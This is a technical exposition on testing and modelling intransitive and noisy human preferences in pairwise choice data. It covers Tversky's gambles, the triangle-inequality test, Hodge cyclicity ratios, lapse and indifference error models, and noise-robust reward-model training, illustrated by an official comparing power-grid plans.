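Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Someone whose choices are noisy will sometimes break this rule by accident, so psychologists state it in terms of choice probabilities. Suppose the person picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires that P(A over C) is at least ½.
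- Strong stochastic transitivity requires that P(A over C) is at least as large as the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C).

A moderate version requires only that P(A over C) be at least as large as the smaller of the two. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* uses all three versions to grade how consistently worms choose between smells.

The probit and logistic models imply the strong version, because the utility gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. The official in the grid example satisfies it, with probabilities of 0.76 for A over B, 0.76 for B over C and 0.92 for A over C. An official with 0.76, 0.76 and 0.60 would satisfy only the weak version. This official's usual choices still rank the plans A, B, C, but the logistic formula can't fit these probabilities, since the first two imply 0.91 for A over C. A and C may be hard to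 compare because they differ in so many ways, and context-dependent choice models can represent that difficulty. Only a violation of the weak version means that the person's usual choices form a circle.

### How often noise alone produces a cycle

Suppose the official's true order is A, B, C, and each answer is wrong with probability e. The three answers can come out circular in two ways. The official might get only the A–C comparison wrong, which has probability (1 − e)²e, or get the other two wrong and A–C right, which has probability e²(1 − e). Adding these gives

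P(circular triple) = e(1 − e)

If the official has a perfectly consistent order but an error rate of 15%, about one triple in eight (12.75%) will be circular. Someone who flips a coin for every answer produces a circular triple 25% of the time. A single observed cycle is therefore very weak evidence of circular preferences.

Taking the majority answer over several repeats helps if the official has a firm view, but not if the official is indifferent between the plans. Each majority is then a coin flip, so the three majorities form a circle 25% of the time, however many times each pair is repeated.

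### Whether individuals really prefer in circles

The best-known evidence for circular preferences comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He asked eight students to choose between five gambles, showing each of the ten pairs 20 times with other questions in between. A later version of the gambles shows the idea:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
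| A | 46% | $22.40 |
| B | 42% | $23.80 |
| C | 38% | $25.20 |
| D | 33% | $26.60 |
| E | 29% | $28.00 |

Neighbouring gambles have almost the same chance of winning, so a person might ignore the difference and take the bigger prize. They would then pick B over A, C over B, D over C and E over D. But A's chance of winning is 17 percentage points higher than E's, which is too big a difference to ignore, so they pick A over E. Tversky reported that some of his students chose this way.

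Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober dispute this in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). They point out that a 1985 reanalysis with the correct statistical test left only one of Tversky's violations significant, and that few of the papers citing him mention the reanalysis. They also argue that a violation of weak stochastic transitivity would be little evidence of circular preferences.

In their example, a student offers his thesis adviser a choice between two meeting places three times a week. Two-thirds of the time, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. The student concludes that she is irrational, but she always picks the closer place, and she teaches in a different building each day. Her order is ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. Each order is consistent, and the circle appears only when the student combines choices from different days. In the terms used here,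 the adviser has preference noise but no circular preferences.

Preference noise can only go so far, though. Any consistent order satisfies at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". However often the order changes, it follows that

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

This is one form of what psychologists call the triangle inequality. The adviser's probabilities add up to exactly 2. If an official makes the circular choice more than two-thirds of the time on each of the three pairs, a changing order of preference can't explain it. Adding ordinary errors to the changing order can't explain it either, because errors pull each probability towards one half.

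Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to 107 data sets, each pooling answers from many people. Twelve fell outside the limits, but only four did so significantly, which is about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level. The researchers drew the same conclusion from Tversky's data and from a new experiment with 18 people.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence against transitivity is "underwhelming" but thinks this test is too lenient. He imagines a person answering the three questions in each of 100 blocks. In 66 blocks the person picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 they make the opposite three choices. Every block is circular, yet the three proportions are each 0.66 and add up to 1.98, which passes the test. These proportions are almost identical to the adviser's, so a researcher has to look at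 the three answers from each block together to tell the two people apart.

Birnbaum prefers a "true and error" model, in which a person has fixed preferences within a block, possibly circular, and makes independent errors. Asking each question twice per block gives the error rate. If 18% of the repeated answers differ, then 2e(1 − e) = 0.18 and e is 0.10. A person whose preferences are truly circular would then give three circular answers in about 73% of blocks, and a person with a consistent order would do so in 9%. If an official's answers are circular in 25% of blocks, the share c of blocks with truly circular preferences follows from

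0.73c + 0.09(1 − c) = 0.25

which gives c = 0.25. If the answers are circular in only 10% of blocks, c is less than 2%.

In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) gave 327 people choices between gambles like Tversky's, but with prizes 100 times larger. They estimated that only about 1% of people had truly circular preferences on the triple they analysed. Error rates for the ten pairs ranged from 4% to 13%, so random errors would produce far more circular choices than truly circular preferences would.

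One of the 18 people in the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues may have had circular preferences. This person chose gamble C over B 80% of the time, D over C 85%, E over D 90%, and B over E 80%. A consistent order can satisfy at most three of these four preferences, so the percentages should add up to at most 300, but they add up to 335. Birnbaum notes that the full circle appeared in 12 of 20 repetitions, which would have a probability of 0.008 if the choices were made independently from changing but consistent orders. However, a circle could have appeared in any of five sets of four gambles for each of the 18 people, so this one may be a coincidence.

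Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, are more sympathetic to Tversky. They reviewed six replications of his task and found that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in ways that a model of attribute-by-attribute comparison predicted. A changing preference order could also produce some of those violations, but it doesn't explain why they go in the predicted direction.

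When a triple comes out circular, noise is a much better first guess than circular preferences. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports on patients whose choices varied a lot but still passed the triangle test, so noisy choices don't necessarily mean circular preferences. But most of the evidence comes from gambles with two attributes. A power plan has many more, which gives an official more opportunities to switch criteria from one pair to the next. The display could also cause cycles. Birnbaum suspects that any real cycles in Tversky's task arose because two nearly equal pie charts looked identical, and a screen that rounds outages to the nearest hour could have the same effect.

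### Testing a suspected cycle

If an official's preferences among three plans look circular, the system can ask about all three pairs again in five blocks, with other questions in between, for a total of 15 repeated questions. With an error rate of 15%, an official with a consistent order would give circular answers in three or more of the five blocks less than 2% of the time. This holds even if the order changes between blocks, as long as it stays the same within each one.

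An indifferent official would give circular answers in at least three of the five blocks about 10% of the time, so the system should also measure how often the official gives different answers to the same pair. The five blocks should exclude the answers that first suggested a cycle, because the system chose this triple on the basis of those answers.

### Counting circular triples

With more plans, an analyst can count how many triples are circular. If the official has compared every pair among n plans once, a formula by the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith gives the count from each plan's wins and losses:

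circular triples = n(n² − 1)/24 − ⅛ Σᵢ (winsᵢ − lossesᵢ)²

For example, if five plans have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins, the number of circular triples is 5 − 16/8 = 3 out of ten. Coin flips would produce 2.5 on average, so these answers show no sign of a consistent order.

It's better to compare the number of circular triples with the number in answers simulated from the fitted utility model than with the number given by the simple formula e(1 − e). Suppose ten plans have utilities 0.5 apart and the noise σ is 0.5, as in the grid example. The official then errs on 24% of comparisons between neighbours but almost never on distant pairs, and the average error rate over all 45 pairs is 6.5%. Putting 6.5% into the formula gives about 7 circular triples out of 120, but the expected number is only 1.4, because errors between neighbours usually swap their places in the order without creating a cycle.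 Seven circular triples would therefore be a strong warning sign for this official, even though the formula predicts about that many.

The number of cycles is also a poor measure of the number of errors. Regenwetter and colleagues describe two sets of preferences over 102 shapes that each differ from a perfect order by one reversed pair, yet one contains a single cycle and the other contains 100. With ten plans, reversing the choice between the best and the worst creates eight circular triples, so one careless click could explain all of them. In a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) similarly object to a numerical index of intransitivity that isn't based on a model of choice. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* recommends an "intransitivity ratio" as one check on a ranking, which seems reasonable if the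 ratio comes with a benchmark for noise.

Another problem is that a search rarely includes all three comparisons in a triple. If the official has compared only A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, there are no complete triples to count, even if the four answers form a circle. In that case, comparing A with C would complete two triples, one of which would have to be circular.

### Measuring how much of the preference is circular

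Counting treats slight and strong preferences alike. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) also uses the strength of each preference. Its method, the Hodge decomposition, splits a set of pairwise preferences into a part that some utility function can explain and a circular part that none can.

The strength of a preference can be expressed as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the utility gap the logistic formula needs when s is 1. Suppose the official's log-odds are 2 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0 for A over C. To fit a utility function, the log-odds for A over C would have to be 2 + 1 = 3.

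The method finds the utilities whose gaps have the smallest total squared error from these numbers. When the official has compared every pair equally often, each plan's utility is its total log-odds against the other plans, divided by the number of plans. The utilities are therefore (2 + 0)/3 = 0.67 for A, (−2 + 1)/3 = −0.33 for B and (−1 + 0)/3 = −0.33 for C.

| Comparison | Log-odds | Best utility fit | Circular part | Actual probability | Fitted probability |
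|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 88% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% | 50% |
| A over C | 0 | 1 | −1 | 50% | 73% |

The circular part has a strength of 1 from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. The squared log-odds add up to 4 + 1 + 0 = 5, and the squares of the circular part add up to 3, so the circular part makes up 60% of that total. Jiang and colleagues call this share the cyclicity ratio and treat a low value as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking.

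The official's usual choices all fit the order A, B, C, so they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. The ratio is high because the preference strengths aren't additive. Since the ratio detects any departure from an additive utility model, a high value doesn't by itself show that the official's preferences are circular.

Noise also raises the ratio. Ten plans form 45 pairs but have only nine independent utility gaps, so a utility function can explain on average only 9/45 of purely random noise, and the other 80% looks circular. With three plans, 33% looks circular. An analyst should compare the observed ratio with these percentages, or preferably with simulations that use the official's own error rate. Estimating the log-odds also requires several answers per pair. If the official always gives the same answer for a pair, the estimated log-odds are infinite unless the analyst adds a small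 amount, such as half an answer, to each side.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Netflix ratings of six films. Their best ranking had a ratio of 0.30, well below the 0.67 that pure noise would give for six items. They also checked individual triples and found that the circular part was several times larger than the fitted gap between *Witness* and *October Sky*, so the order of those two was unreliable even though the ranking as a whole was informative. A grid operator could use the same check to find which plans the model has failed to separate.

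### What a utility model does with a real cycle

Suppose the official picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 90% of the time. If the official compares each pair equally often, the best fit is the three-way tie described earlier, which predicts 50% for every pair.

With more data, the logistic model's 95% interval for the probability of choosing A over B narrows around 50%, although the true value is 90%. The interval runs from about 27% to 73% with 10 answers per pair, from 42% to 58% with 100, and from 47% to 53% with 1,000.

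An indifferent official would produce the same fitted utilities as the circular one, but asking each question twice would distinguish them. The indifferent official would change their answer half the time, and the circular official only 18% of the time. If people repeat their own answers far more often than the model predicts them correctly, and the model has been fitted to enough answers, its assumptions are probably wrong.

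The result is worse when some pairs are compared more often than others, as usually happens in a search. If the official has compared A with B and B with C many times, but never A with C, the logistic model multiplies the two 9-to-1 odds and predicts that A will beat C 98.8% of the time, when A actually wins 10% of the time. If the search had skipped the comparison of A with B instead, the model would rank B first. The recommended plan therefore depends on which pairs the acquisition function selects.

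### Models without a single utility function

The alternative is to model the preference between two plans directly, as a function g(x, x′) that is positive when the person prefers x to x′. The only requirement is that swapping the plans changes the sign, so g(x, x′) = −g(x′, x). A utility model adds the restriction that g(x, x′) = u(x) − u(x′), which rules out circular preferences.

*Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* drops this restriction by changing how the Gaussian process relates one comparison to another. If k measures the similarity of two options, the prior covariance between the comparisons "a against b" and "c against d" is

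utility model: k(a,c) + k(b,d) − k(a,d) − k(b,c)

general model: k(a,c)·k(b,d) − k(a,d)·k(b,c)

Suppose A, B and C are so different that k is 0 between any two of them and 1 between a plan and itself. In the utility model, the comparisons of A with B and of A with C have a correlation of 0.5, because a win over B suggests that A is good. In the general model the correlation is 0, so the model learns how A compares with C only from comparisons in which one plan resembles A and the other resembles C. This lets it represent circular preferences, and the paper proves that with a suitable k it can approximate any continuous preference function that fades to zero for extreme inputs. But it needs many more answers than the utility model. Benavoli similarly says that models of this kind need a lot of data to learn that preferences are transitive.

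In the paper's simulations, 30 items belonged to hidden groups, and each pairing of groups had its own utility function. The utility model's accuracy fell as the number of groups rose from one to two to five, while the general model's accuracy stayed fairly stable. The utility model did better when there was one group and few comparisons.

The paper also tested the models on real contests and citations, training on 70% of the comparisons and predicting the rest:

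| Data | General model | Gaussian process utility model | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fights between chameleons | 78% | 51% | 71% |
| Contests between flat lizards | 83% | 80% | 77% |
| American football matches | 59% | 51% | 65% |
| Which paper cites which | 74% | 66% | 62% |

The paper takes the general model's lead over the Gaussian process utility model as evidence that inconsistent preferences are common, but the logistic regression results in the last column weaken this argument. The logistic regression was trained on each contest in both orders, so it gives the two opponents' features equal and opposite weights. This makes it a utility model in which utility is a weighted sum of features. It beat the general model on football, and on chameleons it came much closer to the general model than the Gaussian process utility model did. Some of the apparent circularity may therefore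 come from a poorly fitting utility model. The four data sets also contain no human preferences, so they can't show how often people's preferences are circular.

Most search methods still assume a single utility function. González and colleagues fit their model to pairs, but treat each preference as the difference between the two options' utilities. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026) uses Chu and Ghahramani's likelihood, which makes the same assumption. Assuming a single utility function is a sensible default when answers are scarce and cycles are rare. A general model that allows cycles is more useful for checking that assumption. If it predicts held-out answers clearly better than several different utility models, the official's preferences may not fit any single utility function.

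### The best plan when preferences are circular

If there is a single utility function, the best plan is the one with the highest utility, but otherwise "best" has several definitions, which can lead to different plans.

A *Condorcet winner* beats every other plan more than half the time. If the three best plans form a circle, no Condorcet winner exists. A *Copeland winner* beats the largest number of other plans, so there is always at least one, but in a circle of three all the plans tie. González and colleagues use a "soft" Copeland score, a plan's average probability of beating the others. They call the plan with the highest soft score the Condorcet winner, which is correct under their assumption of a single utility but not in general.

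For example, suppose plan A beats each of B, C and D 55% of the time, while B beats C and D 95% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, with a soft score of 55%, but B's soft score is 78% because it beats C and D so often. A utility model fitted to evenly spread comparisons would also rank B first. If the official chooses one plan and then faces objections from supporters of each alternative, A is the safer choice. The soft score also depends on which weak plans happen to be on the list, and that dependence is hard to justify when a computer generated most of them.

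If the official's preferences among the top plans are truly circular, the official will usually prefer another plan to whichever one the system recommends. The system should then show all the plans in the circle and explain that the official's comparisons of them conflict. Picking one because its fitted utility is slightly higher would hide the conflict.

### How consistent people can form a circular group

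Grid operators may combine the answers of several officials to get enough data. Suppose one official ranks the plans ABC from best to worst, another BCA and a third CAB. Each official is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox. A utility model fitted to the pooled answers would rate the plans equally, although none of the officials is indifferent.

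If three officials each rank three plans at random, the majority preference is circular in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6%. For large groups the figure approaches 8.8%. Real officials would usually agree more than they would by chance, which makes cycles less likely, but a search that concentrates on the plans that divide the group can make them more likely.

Pooling people's answers can also hide circular preferences. If one official prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and another has the opposite preferences, their combined answers split evenly on every pair and look like those of one indifferent person.

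The adviser's three teaching days show that the same thing can happen with one person's answers from different sessions. An analyst should therefore split the answers by person and by session, and count the cycles again, before concluding that anyone's preferences are circular. If the cycles disappear when the analyst separates the officials' answers, the operator needs to settle a disagreement between people, which a more flexible preference model won't do.

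## Choosing a model of human error

An analyst who uses a single utility function must also choose a likelihood, the formula that turns the difference in utility between two options into the probability of choosing each. The standard probit and logistic formulas assume that people err mainly when the options have similar utilities. Some errors have other causes, such as inattention or unfamiliar options, and these errors can distort the fitted utilities even if the person's values never change.

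### Constant errors and errors on close pairs

The simplest model gives every answer the same chance of being wrong, however far apart the plans are. It suits errors unrelated to the plans, such as those made when a database occasionally swaps the two labels. It describes people less well, since participants in the kidney studies reversed their answers mainly on close pairs.

The choice of error model matters most near the end of a search, when the remaining plans are close in utility. If the official errs 24% of the time on every pair, asking the same question nine times and taking the majority answer finds the better plan about 96% of the time. Under the probit formula with σ = 0.5, nine repeats work equally well for a utility gap of 0.5, but a gap of 0.1 needs about 210 repeats to reach 95%. A system that assumes a constant error rate will therefore become too confident about close plans.

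*A Probabilistic Approach for Model Alignment with Human Comparisons* (Cao and Bayati, 2024) analyses a search that alternates between repeating a comparison and moving to a new one. It proves that the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision if the person's accuracy stays above chance by a fixed margin on every comparison. Assuming such a margin is generous when the options are close. The paper also uses answers from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to estimate how quickly accuracy decays.

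### Lapses of attention

A lapse is an answer that the person gives without really comparing the options. If a share λ of answers are coin flips, the probability becomes

P(A over B) = λ/2 + (1 − λ)·Φ( (u(A) − u(B)) / (√2·σ) )

Suppose the utility gap between two plans is 3, σ is 0.5, and the official clicks on the worse plan while answering the phone. The plain probit formula puts the probability of this answer at about 1 in 90,000, so the answer adds a penalty of 11.4 (its negative log-likelihood) to the fit. If the model treats 5% of answers as coin flips, the probability is about 1 in 40 and the penalty is 3.7.

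| Error model | Penalty for the careless answer | Pull on the utility gap |
|---|---|---|
| Probit | 11.4 | 6.3 |
| Logistic | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| Probit with 1% coin flips | 5.3 | 0.01 |
| Probit with 5% coin flips | 3.7 | 0.003 |

The last column is the rate at which the penalty falls as the model shrinks the gap. The careless answer shifts the fitted utilities a lot under plain probit, but hardly at all in the models with coin flips. Errors on close pairs have nearly as much influence with coin flips as without. For a wrong answer at a gap of 0.5, the rate is 1.8 under plain probit and 1.7 with 5% coin flips.

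If the official compares the two distant plans 40 times and makes one careless error, the best probit fit shrinks the gap from 3 to 1.4. The model with 5% coin flips can fit the same answers without shrinking the gap, because it predicts one such error in 40. If the plain model is also used to estimate σ, the careless answer may raise the noise estimate for every pair.

Repeated easy questions give a rough value for the lapse rate, λ. On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, participants in the second kidney study went against their usual choice 0.4% to 1% of the time. Someone who answers at random still gives their usual answer half the time, so this suggests a lapse rate of about 1% to 2%. The exact value matters little, because setting λ to even 1% removes almost all of the pull that lapses have on the fitted utilities.

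The lapse model makes the fitting problem non-convex, so the fit should be run from several starting points. It will also count a surprising answer as a careless error, when that answer may be the first sign of a harm the utility model leaves out, such as a plan cutting power to a hospital. The system should therefore repeat questions that get surprising answers.

### Noisy labels in reward models

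Developers of language models have the same problem on a larger scale, because they train reward models on comparisons from many annotators. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, assume that each label flips with a constant probability η. They train the reward model with the loss

−ln( (exp(Δ) + a) / (exp(Δ) + 1) ), with a = η/(1 − η)

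where Δ is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. Apart from a constant, this is the logistic likelihood with a share 2η of coin flips. The ordinary logistic loss pulls hardest on the labels that most contradict the model, which are often the wrong ones. The pull of the new loss peaks at Δ = ½ ln a and vanishes for strongly contradicted labels. With η at 20%, the strongest possible pull is a third of the ordinary maximum.

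Nobody knows the true flip rate. Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating it does no harm if one answer in each pair is certainly better, so that every disagreement is an error. The proof doesn't cover an official whose choices are naturally graded. In that case, overestimating the flip rate may preserve the order of the plans, but it exaggerates how much better one is than another. If the official picks A over B 76% of the time with no flips, a model that assumes 20% flips will give an error-free probability of 93% and more than double the fitted utility gap between A and B.

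Estimates of the actual noise differ. Wang and colleagues put it at 20% to 40% of labels in real datasets, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) considers 5% to 20% enough to cover most annotation. The guide describes another correction, for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model first. With a flip rate ε, the corrected loss is

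( (1 − ε)·loss for the label as given − ε·loss for the reversed label ) / (1 − 2ε)

On average, this cancels the effect of the flips, but at ε = 0.4 it counts each label three times and subtracts the reversed label twice, which greatly amplifies random variation. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because the labels contain no information.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how much randomly flipped labels harm training. It uses another reward model to compare models trained with some labels flipped against one trained by standard DPO on the original labels. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Standard DPO's win rate fell from 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped to 34.5% with 30% flipped. The paper's method gives less weight to labels it flags as likely flips, and its win rate stayed above 50% at every flip rate, which may mean that some of the original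 labels were wrong too. The method doesn't reverse the flagged labels, because at most half of them were flagged correctly.

Models trained on large datasets can tolerate a lot of random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with half its labels randomised still scored 0.757 and 0.629 on two benchmarks where chance is 0.5. An official who answers 60 questions provides far less data to offset such errors.

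Random flips are also the easiest errors to correct. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests flips that depend on answer length and make shorter answers appear better. Its method, which gives less weight to comparisons that look fragile, beat other noise-robust methods on both random and length-dependent flips. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip probability vary between comparisons. Neither approach can distinguish a consistent mistake in favour of short answers from a real preference for brevity.

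### When the person can't tell the options apart

People often see no difference between two options, and a forced choice then records a guess. Erarslan, Päiväkumpu and colleagues (2025), in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, add a third answer, "no difference", and a just-noticeable difference γ. The person perceives the utility gap Δ plus noise, and reports a preference only if the perceived gap is larger than γ in either direction:

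P(prefers A) = Φ( (Δ − γ) / (√2·σ) )

P(prefers B) = Φ( (−Δ − γ) / (√2·σ) )

The official reports "no difference" with the remaining probability. With a gap of 0.5, σ at 0.5 and γ at 0.3, the official prefers A 61% of the time, prefers B 13% of the time and reports no difference 26% of the time. If the screen forces a choice and the official guesses when they see no difference, they choose A about 74% of the time, almost the same as the 76% under plain probit. The threshold is therefore very hard to estimate unless the screen offers "no difference" as an answer.

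Erarslan and colleagues tested the model on seven mathematical functions, using answers simulated from their own formula. Between 10% and 34% of random pairs fell below the threshold. After 30 iterations, the model ranked random pairs more accurately when it learned γ than when γ was fixed at zero. On the three smooth functions, which they consider most like human utilities, learning γ raised accuracy from 82.0% to 90.2%, from 78.1% to 84.3% and from 91.7% to 98.8%. Regret also fell. The acquisition function of Lin and colleagues did better when every answer was definite. The threshold began to matter once about 10% of comparisons resulted in indifference.

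They also ran the search with three operators of a food extruder, a machine that turns plant protein into a meat substitute. Each operator compared every new sample with the one before it, because older samples had gone cold. Over 30 iterations, each operator reported no difference two to four times, and the fitted thresholds were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05. All three were satisfied with the final settings and failed to find better ones by hand. The trial had no comparison group without the threshold, so it supports the whole procedure rather than the threshold in particular.

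An official may also choose "no difference" to avoid deciding between two plans that are bad in different ways. The model treats that answer as evidence that the plans have nearly equal utility. A separate "can't decide" button would distinguish indecision from indifference, although people may not use the buttons consistently.

### Noise that depends on the option

An official who has managed rolling blackouts for years may compare two blackout schedules reliably but struggle to judge a plan built on household batteries. Statisticians call noise that varies in this way heteroscedastic. The variation is hard to estimate from the comparisons alone, because inconsistent choices could result from high noise or from a small difference in utility between the options.

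Sinaga, Martinelli and Kaski (2024), in *Anchor-Based Heteroscedastic Noise for Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, get the missing information from the person. Before the search, the person lists a few "anchors", which are options they expect to judge reliably. The method places a smooth bump around each anchor and averages the bumps into a reliability score q(x). The noise variance of option x is then

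σ²(x) = a·exp(−q(x))

where a sets the overall noise level. With a = 1, two options far from any anchor have a noise variance of 1 each, so the better one wins 64% of the time if the gap is 0.5. If q is 2 for both options, it wins 83% of the time.

Sinaga and colleagues also give a logistic version, which divides each option's utility by that option's noise level before comparing the two. Two equally good options then don't always have a 50% chance each, because the familiar one is chosen more often if their utility is positive and less often if it's negative. Adding a constant to every utility therefore changes the predictions, a problem the probit version doesn't have.

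Their acquisition functions are risk-averse, meaning that they penalise noisy options. One of them, RAHBO, scores an option as

estimated utility + 2 × its standard deviation − 10 × the noise variance

Suppose a familiar plan G has an estimated utility of 0.8, a standard deviation of 0.2 and a noise variance of 0.135. An unfamiliar plan H has an estimated utility of 1.5, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a noise variance of 1. Without the penalty, G scores 1.2 and H scores 2.5. With it, G scores −0.15 and H scores −7.5, so the search avoids H even though H is probably better.

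Sinaga and colleagues tested three such rules on mathematical functions and on sushi and candy preference data, with 13 types of sushi and 12 chocolate candies as anchors. The rules selected less noisy pairs and usually improved a risk-adjusted score, which subtracts ten times the noise from the utility. This improvement is partly by design, because the rules penalise the same noise that the score subtracts. Measured by utility alone, they performed about as well as the standard rules on most tests and better on the candy data, apart from one rule. On a function with six inputs, only one of the three remained competitive, because anchors cover a large space poorly.

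Anchors closer to the best option sped up the search, but a person who already knew where that option was would need little help finding it. An operator who wants the best plan could keep the variable noise in the likelihood and make the penalty small or zero. Utility estimates then rely less on unreliable answers, and the search can still explore unfamiliar plans.

### Random changes in the person's priorities

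Preference noise makes some pairs noisier than others for a different reason. Suppose utility is a weighted sum of outcomes, and the weights vary from answer to answer around an average w with covariance matrix V. If d lists the differences in outcomes between A and B, then

P(A over B) = Φ( w·d / √(dᵀVd + 2σ²) )

The term dᵀVd grows with the size of the trade-off. For example, suppose the weights on outages and cost each average 1, with independent standard deviations of 0.3, and σ is 0.5. If A is half a unit better than B on outages and costs the same, the official picks A 76% of the time. If A is 3 units better on outages and 2.5 units worse on cost, the utility gap is still 0.5, but the official picks A only 64% of the time.

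This fits the finding of Keswani and colleagues that people reverse their choices more often on pairs with more trade-offs. Under a plain probit model, the second result would imply a smaller utility gap. With four outcomes, the random-weight model adds four variances, or ten parameters if the weights can vary together. One official's answers may not be enough to estimate these, so the operator would have to pool answers from several officials or use strong priors.

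### Choices that depend on what else is on the screen

*Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 70% of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. Adding a London trip without coffee raises the share choosing London with coffee to 40%. Psychologists call this a context effect, because the new option can change the choice between the other two even if nobody wants it.

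De Peuter and colleagues build on a theory in which such choices are a sensible response to uncertainty. The person has only a noisy estimate of each option's utility, plus rough comparisons of each attribute ("cheaper", "about the same"), which are sometimes wrong. The person combines this evidence by Bayes' theorem and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. London with coffee is clearly better than London without it, and that evidence raises the first option's expected utility.

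Computing these probabilities exactly is too slow, so De Peuter and colleagues train one neural network to predict the expected utilities and another to predict the choices. They call this model CRCS. An alternative, the linear context logit (LCL), adjusts the weight on each attribute according to the average attributes of the available options. LC-CRCS combines the two models.

The table gives the total negative log-likelihood on held-out human choices, so lower is better.

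| Choices | Bradley-Terry | LCL | CRCS | LC-CRCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Two voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Six cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Three rental properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

LC-CRCS improved on Bradley-Terry by 4% to 7% on three datasets and by 1% on the car dataset, where De Peuter and colleagues suspect that the networks had too few training examples. In another test, each model chose 25 questions for each of 75 participants in the property study. From the first question on, CRCS and LC-CRCS predicted the remaining choices significantly better than the other models. CRCS has many context effects built in, while LCL has to learn them from the answers.

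The hotel and property studies were designed to provoke context effects, so the benefit in an ordinary search is probably smaller. A pairwise search also has no third option on the screen. Only the two districts in the table involve a pairwise task, and all the models there used a weighted sum of attributes as the utility function, so some of LCL's advantage may come from that restriction. In a pairwise comparison, if average cost shifts the weight on outages exactly as much as average outages shift the weight on cost, LCL is mathematically the same as a fixed, curved utility function with no context effects. An analyst should therefore try a more flexible utility function before concluding that the official's choices depend on context.

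### How far a slightly wrong error model moves the utilities

Every model of human error is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether small mistakes in the model cause only small errors in the learned utilities. Most of the theory on this concerns learning a reward function (a utility function for sequences of actions) from a person's behaviour rather than from pairwise choices.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. The pessimistic result is that, for any dataset of continuous actions, one can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, but whose inferred reward is wrong by more than half the largest possible squared error. This person departs from the model at precisely the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

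The optimistic result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. In that case

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real and assumed choice probabilities

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the divergence halves the bound. In simulations with short-sighted or overconfident people, and with a model of 10 human players of a lunar landing game, the reward error shrank as the assumed behaviour approached the real behaviour. However, the real person's choice probabilities have to satisfy the condition too, and those of a person with occasional lapses don't.

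*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) is much less reassuring. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward parameters, which can be tiny even when two reward functions rank everything in opposite orders. Using a measure based on rankings, they prove that no continuous model of behaviour guarantees a small reward error after a small change in behaviour. Even a slightly wrong assumption about how much people discount the future can produce a large error.

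The results about discounting don't apply to one-off comparisons of plans. The sensitivity to small changes carries over to pairwise choices, but it's less alarming there. With σ at 0.5, an official with a utility gap of 0.01 picks A 50.6% of the time, and one with a gap of −0.01 picks A 49.4% of the time, so a tiny error in the assumed probabilities can reverse the ranking. Skalse and Abate's measure doesn't depend on the size of the rewards, so this reversal would count as a complete failure, even though the operator loses only 0.01 in utility. Skalse and Abate also confirm that a wrong noise level alone leaves the ranking intact.

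In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that treating a person's bias as random error harms the inferred reward far more than the bias itself does. A biased person's choices can still be informative if the model describes the bias correctly.

The standard models are also weak when preferences are nearly certain, as *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows for Bradley-Terry. Suppose the official picks both A and C over B 99% of the time. The model predicts a 50% chance of A over C. If the official instead picks A over B 99.9% of the time, the prediction rises to 91%. A lapse rate of 1% or 2% is enough to hide the difference between 99% and 99.9%, so comparisons with a very bad plan provide little information about which of two good plans is better.

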